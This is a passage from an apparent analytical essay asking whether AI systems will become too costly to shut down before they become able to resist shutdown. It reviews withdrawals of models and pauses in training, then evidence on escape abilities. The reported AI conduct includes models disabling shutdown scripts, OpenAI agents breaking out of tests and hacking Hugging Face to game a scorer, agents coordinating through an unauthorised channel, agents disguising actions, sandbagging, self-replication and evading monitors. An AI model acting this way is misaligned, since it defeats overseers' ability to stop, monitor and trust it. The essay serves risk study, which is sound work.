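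A memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, contractors had the same deadline for their Pentagon work. The memo allowed exemptions only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", and only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant one. These terms made allowance for entrenchment, since the more a unit depended on Claude, the stronger its case for keeping it.

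When Hegseth made his announcement, Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and the United States went to war with Iran the next day. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

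Many of the people carrying out the order disliked it. In a Reuters report that Military Times carried, a contractor said the Pentagon's IT staff hated the move because they had finally gotten operators comfortable with AI. Some users were "slow-rolling" the replacement while still building automated workflows with Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay the phase-out, betting that the two sides would reach an agreement. Others complied because, as an official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Excel.

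The formula for p*, the probability of danger at which a shutdown becomes worthwhile, leaves out this sort of resistance. It treats a shutdown as something an overseer either orders or doesn't. Hegseth ordered one, but the people who had to carry it out would themselves lose the tool. A shutdown can be slow and patchy even when nobody disputes the overseer's authority and the system doesn't defend itself.

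Private contractors seem to have moved faster than Pentagon staff. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes an investor who said, within days of the announcement, that ten of his firms had backed off using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. Delay could lose these firms a contract, while it could let a Pentagon analyst keep using a preferred tool for another month.

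The removal went faster than predicted. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and identifying targets, looked like the hardest case because its maker, Palantir, had built parts of it with Anthropic's coding tool and would have to rebuild them. Yet on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the transition had "been great".

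On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The 180 days had run out on 2 September, so it finished about a month late and about seven months after the original announcement. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, makes the transition sound less smooth than Michael did. Several people familiar with the matter said that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and described it as part of Maven. Both accounts could be roughly right if most of Maven had switched while some users kept the old tools. But Michael had reason to understate the difficulty of the removal, and some of the BBC's sources may have had reason to exaggerate it.

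Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. Most of that gap probably comes from restrictions on the government's unclassified AI platform, where the official could not build agents, so it is a poor comparison of the models. Nobody involved estimated the dollar cost to the Pentagon of rebuilding software or losing working time.

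The removal has not been reversed. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain designation 2–1, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. A month earlier a judge in California had sided with Anthropic on the administration's broader restrictions. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

This case is the best evidence so far that an organisation can get rid of a model it has come to rely on, but it is weaker evidence of what an organisation would do if the model were dangerous. Davies's memo warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" if an adversary exploited the systems, yet the department kept using Claude in a war for months. Perhaps officials did not really believe the warning, since the quarrel had been about contract terms. Or perhaps they believed it but thought that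 fighting without Claude would be worse, much as the director of the intelligence agency thought about her agents. The first explanation seems likelier to me, but only because of how the quarrel began. In either case, a dangerous system would have had seven more months of access to military intelligence.

### Pauses at OpenAI

Developers have also stopped work on their own models. A training pause takes nothing away from customers, so it is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product. But it delays the developer, which matters when rivals are only a few months behind.

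OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. On 7 August it said it would slow development of its next model, Astra, until it had safeguards to match the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

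OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" from the new security work but gave no total. It estimated that its expanded monitoring, which continues long after a pause ends, uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. Astra launched in early September.

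The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. During training, an agent tasked with looking up information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to reach a public chatbot. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that automated monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models. ChatGPT and the service it sells to other developers kept running.

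OpenAI resumed this work on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company prepared by setting teams of agents to break out of its research environments. Some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI patched the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It had already decided not to restart the run where the September incident happened.

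Outsiders could check only some of this. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself decided when the pause could end. It expects to need more pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

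In late September OpenAI also cancelled its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Shelving a model before release is among the least disruptive kinds of shutdown, because no customer has started using it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

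### Anthropic's delay

After its own agents escaped from tests run by outside firms, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work over the summer. It also froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused training it considered inessential. A second essay by Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment and says that no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

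According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller internal research has continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to working on safety and security. The company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company's October filing for its stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The author accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but notes that products kept shipping. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on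 the day of Amodei's essay. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is not good evidence that investors welcomed the delay, though they evidently didn't panic.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, which is plausible. A METR study in November found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, even a short wait gives up a lot of progress, and the loss grows as the models get better at research. AI developers may be among the first customers to become unable to do without their own products.

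Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown they will do so for a few weeks. In August, Axios reported that both were slowing some releases or pausing some work, "but neither is stopping" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That was still true in early December.

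### The return of GPT-4o

The clearest case of users forcing a company to bring a model back began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, with almost no warning, removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. OpenAI removed them because it regarded the new model as better and wanted a simpler menu, not because of safety concerns. Software developers could still pay to use GPT-4o in their own products.

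Many users were furious. Some had built their work around GPT-4o's behavior, but others missed its warmth and described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and it returned within the week. He later said OpenAI would give plenty of notice before any future removal.

A substitute for GPT-4o was available immediately and was more capable by most ordinary measures, but it didn't satisfy people who valued GPT-4o's manner more than its ability. Sourbut had expected emotional attachment to cause some of the earliest pressure against unplugging AI, and here the company reversed its decision in a day because of it. But the company had little reason to refuse, since it could restore the model easily and had no danger to weigh against the complaints.

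OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but this time the company went ahead. Most users had moved to newer models during the six months when both were available, so GPT-4o was much easier to withdraw than before.

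GPT-4o may also have harmed some of the people most attached to it. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that the model played a part in suicides, and OpenAI disputes the claims. If a court or regulator ordered the removal of a companion model because it harmed its users, those users might object the loudest.

### The cases side by side

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon | Developers' pauses in 2026 | GPT-4o |
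|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | US government, though Anthropic had to extend the ban to everyone | Trump and Hegseth | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Reason | A reported jailbreak | A dispute over military uses | Escapes by agents at OpenAI; a higher safety standard at Anthropic | A newer model |
| Level of shutdown | One new model | One developer's models, for one customer | Training and some internal use, with no released model withdrawn | One old model, in ChatGPT only |
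| How long it took or lasted | 19 days for Fable 5 | About seven months to remove | Two weeks, then 11 days, at OpenAI; at least six weeks at Anthropic | Less than a week in 2025; permanent from 2026 |
| What people used instead | Opus 4.8 and rivals' models | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and some Excel | Models already released | GPT-5 and its successors |
| Cost | Customers redirected their software; no total | Rebuilt software and lost working time; no total | Delayed research and extra monitoring; no total | Disrupted work and upset users; no total |
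| Who objected | Anthropic | Anthropic, staff and contractors | A critic doubted Anthropic's delay | Attached users |
| Reversed? | Yes for Fable 5, partly for Mythos 5 | No | OpenAI resumed on 1 October; Anthropic plans to start in January | Yes, then retired |

### Going without a substitute

None of these withdrawals left people without a frontier model for long. The Pentagon came closest, because Claude was the only one on its classified systems in March 2026, and it kept Claude until other models were ready. An overseer dependent on an entrenched AI system would do this, but so would a sensible manager who didn't think the system was dangerous. Telling these explanations apart would require a case in which officials had good evidence of danger and no substitute, and there hasn't been one.

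The staff who went back to Excel worked without Claude, at least for some tasks. An official called the change wasteful, which suggests that the work still got done. But these staff had done such work by hand until a year or two earlier. Analysts who joined after Claude arrived might have managed less well.

The sample is also biased towards systems that were easy to shut down. Companies and governments tend to withdraw a system when they can manage without it, and they announce it when they do. An official who considered withdrawing a model but decided that hospitals could not cope without it would have no reason to announce that decision. So a list of completed withdrawals would look reassuring even if overseers had left the most dangerous systems running.

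Some of what happened would also apply to an order to stop all frontier models. Anthropic complied with the June directive the day it arrived, so the US government can get an American developer to switch off a model quickly. But Anthropic also said that Kimi K2.7, a model from a Chinese company, could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The Commerce Department has no comparable power to make a Chinese company switch off its model, so if only the American models were withdrawn, anyone with access to Kimi K2.7 could still use it to find those flaws.

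The timings are much less applicable to a shutdown of every frontier model. The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude when three other companies were competing for the work with models that were roughly as good. If every frontier model had stopped at once, the Pentagon would have had to hire and train analysts or write ordinary software. That would almost certainly have taken longer, so seven months is roughly a minimum.

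The measures now under discussion are unlikely to provide the missing test either, because they would all restrict models that customers have never had. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on a common ceiling for their models' capabilities until they can monitor those models better. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies, or halting the training of more advanced ones.

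## How close AI systems are to resisting a shutdown

All the models in those cases stopped when somebody turned them off, so overseers have so far been able to treat q, the chance that a shutdown attempt succeeds, as nearly 100%.

Nobody can safely measure q directly, because that would mean letting a dangerous system try to escape. Researchers instead test the abilities a system would need to resist a shutdown. It would have to either persuade people not to stop it, or keep working after an order to stop, act without people noticing, run on computers its developer doesn't control, and hold on to those computers for months.

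### Why one ability is not enough

A frontier model needs racks of specialised chips, and whoever runs the data centre can cut the power even if the model ignores every stop command. A copy hidden on somebody else's server could outlast the original, but the server's owner could wipe it once it was found. To survive a determined search, a system would have to escape undetected and then find new machines faster than people cleared the old ones.

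Persuasion can prevent people from attempting a shutdown, but it wouldn't make an attempt fail, because the shutdown mechanism would still work. The system would have to persuade everyone with the authority to stop it, including people who have never communicated with it.

An escape takes several abilities, so a system's chance of escaping is lower than its score on any one test. If an escape took five steps and a system managed each one 80% of the time, it would complete all five in about 33% of attempts. If it managed each step half the time, it would succeed in about 3%. But developers run thousands of copies of a model at once, and when a failure goes unnoticed, another copy can try. A hundred independent attempts at 3% each have a better than 95% chance of including a success, so the risk depends heavily on whether the overseer notices the failures.

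### Ignoring an instruction to stop

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of simple problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. In more than 100,000 trials across 13 models, several models sometimes disabled the script. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models did so in up to 97% of trials.

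Critics thought the models might be confused, because the researchers had told them to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated an early version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They added an instruction that shutdown took priority over the task, and the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade's larger experiment also found that wording greatly affected how often models resisted. But confusion doesn't explain all of the resistance, because models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put the rules that are supposed to take precedence.

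*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether such results support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when the consequences would be catastrophic.

The dispute over motive matters less for estimating the resistance point than how little the models had to do. They defeated a script on a computer they were already using, and nobody tried a second method of stopping them. An earlier result has a similar limitation. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the model attempted to escape in a small percentage of cases, after strong prompting to achieve its goal at all costs. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) notes that the tests did not show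 that o1 could have escaped.

### Copying itself onto other computers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures the skills a model would need to spread across the internet. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, covers getting money and computing power, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, copying the model onto new machines, and staying there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and renting computers from a cloud provider.

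AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These rates are for separate, simplified tasks, so they don't measure a model's chance of escaping. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves and staying on the new machines. To escape, a model would have to do all of this in sequence without anyone noticing, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI also had no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

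*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports a May test in which several models broke into a vulnerable server and installed a working copy of a model there, with everything needed to run it. The copies then did the same to new targets. Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, did as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and can run on consumer hardware.

These servers had known weaknesses, and breaking into them is much easier than surviving while people search for the copies. A closed frontier model would also have to get its weights past its developer's security, whereas Qwen's are already public. An open model is hard to shut down even if it never resists, because once thousands of people have downloaded it, an overseer can't be sure they have all obeyed an order to delete it. Most open models lag behind the frontier, though, so it may be easier to manage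 without them than to delete every copy.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two relevant studies had conflicting results. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the May test. They also note that researchers may not be able to run the most convincing experiment responsibly.

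### Breaking into defended networks

A system would need hacking skills to escape its current machines and find new ones. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks. By late 2025, the best models completed about half, and one had completed some tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience.

Models did worse when they had to carry out a long attack. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are practice computer networks where a model has to complete a chain of steps with little human help. AISI reported results for the first three stages of a nine-stage range. Models completed the easiest of the three increasingly often but rarely completed the other two, even though AISI tested each stage separately.

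The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stresses that all these results come from controlled tests and do not assess real-world risk. The results are also becoming outdated. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on its narrower set of tests was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend. Two months later, OpenAI's agents carried out a long attack on a real company.

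### What OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without open internet access. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it was already selling, also took part.

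Agents reached the public internet on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, ran their own code on 41 servers and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories. No person directed the attack, and some of the flaws the agents exploited were previously unknown.

METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators had only six days on site. To read the records, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

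The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how agents had found their answers.

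Agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message channel for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined in anyway. Self-preservation seems to have been at most a minor motive, since some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs but would give the others useful information. This offers some reassurance about machines developing a survival instinct, but it might still worry an overseer, because stopping one agent achieves little when hundreds of others can carry on its work.

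Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged other cases in which their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

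### How people stopped the agents

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, with help from its own AI agents. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert on its own network the day before. For a week, Hugging Face knew about the attack but had no authority over the models responsible, and OpenAI, which had that authority, didn't know the models were its own.

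OpenAI then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July, staff had locked down the weights and reported that all work with that family of research models had stopped. On 29 July they found one more version still running and shut it down.

The attack is strong evidence that agents can leave a test environment and break into a professionally defended company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests. The attack is much weaker evidence that agents could survive a determined shutdown. The agents ran commands on other companies' machines, but the models still ran on hardware that OpenAI controlled. Many agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, and the attack tailed off. OpenAI's account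 of its response mentions no agent that kept running after staff found it and turned it off.

Partial measures failed, however. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. The company took the service offline, removed the agents' credentials and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet. On 19 July, agents running a different model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access, so access could persist after the agents that first obtained it were gone.

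The version found on 29 July is also worrying, even though nothing suggests it was hiding. OpenAI was searching its own computers hard for models it had built, and it still took six more days to find the last one. A system trying to hide would presumably have taken longer to find.

### Acting unnoticed

Poor communication at OpenAI did more to hide the agents' activity than the agents' own efforts did. A team there had seen some of the unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led security staff to the agents' message channel, but the on-call team advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. The people who led the response to the takeover on 5 July didn't understand the channel's significance. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

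Some agents falsified records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined contained at least one action that the agent had disguised as another. The cases they found were small, fairly obvious attempts to fool the automated scorer rather than people, though they can't rule out having missed subtler ones. They found no sign that agents had managed to erase earlier entries by 13 July, when the period they examined ended.

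Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents were barely trying to be sneaky and could easily have done better if they had focused on deceiving people. She worries most about a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running secretly inside the AI company and bring newer, more capable models into the group. They wouldn't have to steal their own weights or rent computers, because the company would keep supplying both. She thinks this could become feasible within months. The forecast is her own and goes well beyond the investigation's findings, but the version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July makes it easier to believe.

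A system could also conceal its abilities by doing badly on tests on purpose. AISI found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to evade automated monitors. AISI had not caught a model doing so without being told to.

Developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, which becomes less useful if models can do more without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this ability by how long the same tasks take people. Without written reasoning, Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the figure could be as low as eight minutes or as high as an hour. Astra did too well for the tests to measure this precisely. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. A monitor would still see Astra's actions, but hidden reasoning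 that would take a person half an hour is enough to work out a short plan.

Monitoring has also improved, judging by how quickly OpenAI caught the agent that reached a public chatbot in September. Whether agents can act unnoticed depends on how well people monitor them, so a developer can use better monitoring to delay the point at which its models could resist control, without making them less capable.

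### Talking people out of a shutdown

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is stronger evidence, because people can easily tell a researcher they have changed their minds when they haven't.

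Still, someone deciding whether to donate has little at stake and no reason to suspect the system, whereas the director of the intelligence agency would already suspect it and could consult colleagues or stop reading its messages. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on persuasion "weakly plausible", partly because it comes from narrow experiments. The danger seems greater before anyone is suspicious. A system that had given the director good advice for five years could discourage a shutdown without having to win an argument about it, by occasionally mentioning how badly the agency had coped before it arrived.

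### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of what AI agents can do on their own. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It is measured in human working time, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for 12 hours.

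Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data in October 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | 80% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

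The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a very wide confidence interval and is near the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but warns that its measurements are unreliable beyond that. The growth trend is clearer than any single estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on its previous set of tasks. Changing the tasks also raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so comparisons between individual models need some caution.

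The time horizon is at best a rough guide to whether a model could resist a shutdown. Nobody is trying to stop the model while it works on METR's tasks, and it doesn't matter whether anyone notices a mistake. If one mistake would expose an escape attempt, the 80% column is more relevant than the 50% column, and even an 80% success rate is far too low. The 80% horizon barely rose between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, while the 50% horizon doubled. But the time horizon can also understate what a group of agents could do, because METR measures one agent at a time. At Hugging Face, agents shared discoveries and made progress that none of them would have made alone.

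### Developers' risk assessments

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, including by copying themselves out of the company or running secretly and persistently inside it. One general reason Anthropic thought the risk was low was that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, as METR noted in its review. That reason was much weaker by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 could do half of the tasks that took people 12 hours, though Anthropic can still point to its security and monitoring.

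After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems without sufficient safeguards, and that many other models, including open ones, would soon be able to do the same. It also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That may be right, but those safeguards were not running during the attack, so nobody has seen how they handle 700 agents working together.

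### Where each ability stands

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that the evidence points that way but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. None of the 19 studies they reviewed scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The Hugging Face attack has since provided some evidence from real use.

| Ability | Shown in the real world | Shown in tests | Not shown |
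|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an instruction to stop | Agents have acted against users' intentions, though not necessarily after an order to stop | Some models disabled a shutdown script, in up to 97% of trials | Continuing after an engineer cuts the power |
| Acting unnoticed | OpenAI's agents misbehaved for weeks, mostly because staff missed the signs | Models hide their abilities when told to | Staying hidden for months from people who are looking |
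| Running outside the developer's systems | Agents ran commands on other companies' computers while the models stayed on OpenAI's | Models copied themselves onto vulnerable servers, and the copies did the same | A closed frontier model getting its own weights out and running elsewhere |
| Keeping resources over time | Access lasted for days and outlived individual agents | Some success on simplified tasks | Replacing lost computers faster than people can find and clear them |
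| Persuading people not to act | No known case of a model talking an overseer out of a shutdown | AI beat debate champions and professional canvassers | Persuading a suspicious overseer who has good evidence of danger |

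## Which threshold is likely to come first

No AI system has yet shown all the abilities it would need to survive a determined attempt to shut it down. As far as anyone knows, no overseer has left a system running despite good evidence that it was dangerous because stopping it would cost too much. Both thresholds seem to lie ahead, so comparing them means estimating how far off each is and how fast it is approaching.

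### A simple model

If something doubles at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach a threshold is

time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The logarithm counts the doublings still needed. Something that has to grow eightfold needs three doublings, so it takes three years if it doubles every year. The formula works for the shutdown cost and, more roughly, for the ability to resist, if METR's time horizon is used as a measure of that ability.

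Which threshold comes first depends heavily on the assumed thresholds and growth rates. For illustration, suppose the cost of a shutdown doubles every year and must grow 16-fold before overseers would refuse to pay it. That would take four doublings, or 48 months. Suppose also that a system needs a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, to survive a determined shutdown attempt, and that the horizon is now 16 hours and doubles every four months. The horizon must grow 125-fold, which takes almost seven doublings, or about 28 months. Under these assumptions, the system could resist a shutdown about 20 months before overseers would refuse to pay for one.

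If the cost only has to grow fourfold and doubles every six months, entrenchment takes 12 months and comes 16 months before the AI can resist control, even though the assumptions about the AI's abilities are the same.

A 16-fold increase roughly matches the earlier worked example. There, $10 trillion of harm was at stake, the chance of danger was 15% and a shutdown was certain to work, so the overseer would refuse to order one once it cost more than $1.5 trillion, which is 15 times the starting cost.

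The 16-hour horizon is already out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 hours in about 20 months, by the summer of 2028.

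### The missing measurements

Nobody knows how fast the shutdown cost is growing, and the doubling times of the available proxies differ by a factor of more than six. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in a year, doubling every 3.2 months. Over roughly the same period, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%, and the number of ChatGPT users grew by half. At those rates, each would take about 21 months to double.

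The table gives the months until entrenchment at each of these speeds and at two speeds in between.

| Growth still needed in the shutdown cost | Doubles every 3.2 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 6 | 12 | 24 | 42 |
| 16-fold | 13 | 24 | 48 | 84 |
| 64-fold | 19 | 36 | 72 | 126 |

If resistance is 20 months away, entrenchment comes first in four of the 12 cells, and three of those four require dependence to grow as fast as Anthropic's revenue. The cells aren't equally likely, so four out of 12 isn't the probability that entrenchment comes first.

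The threshold for resistance is just as uncertain. If AI needed a time horizon of 200 hours to resist control, it would be able to in about eight months. If it needed 20,000 hours, it would take about 32 months. A tenfold error in either threshold moves its date by 3.3 doubling times, which is a year for the time horizon but more than three years for a shutdown cost that doubles annually. So unless dependence is growing very quickly, the bigger gap in our knowledge is the shutdown cost, which hardly anyone tries to measure.

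Sienicki and Sienicki define the gap between AI capability and human control as one quantity minus the other, but warn that neither has an agreed scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the same problem with a simpler milestone, the automation of coding. In its August 2026 update, the group acknowledges that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. The uncertainty is greater for resisting control, because surviving a search differs from a coding task in more than length.

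Steady doubling also has to end. Three more doublings would give ChatGPT more users than there are people. The shutdown cost could keep rising after everyone had signed up, since people can hand over increasingly important work, but not necessarily at the old rate.

### The case for entrenchment first

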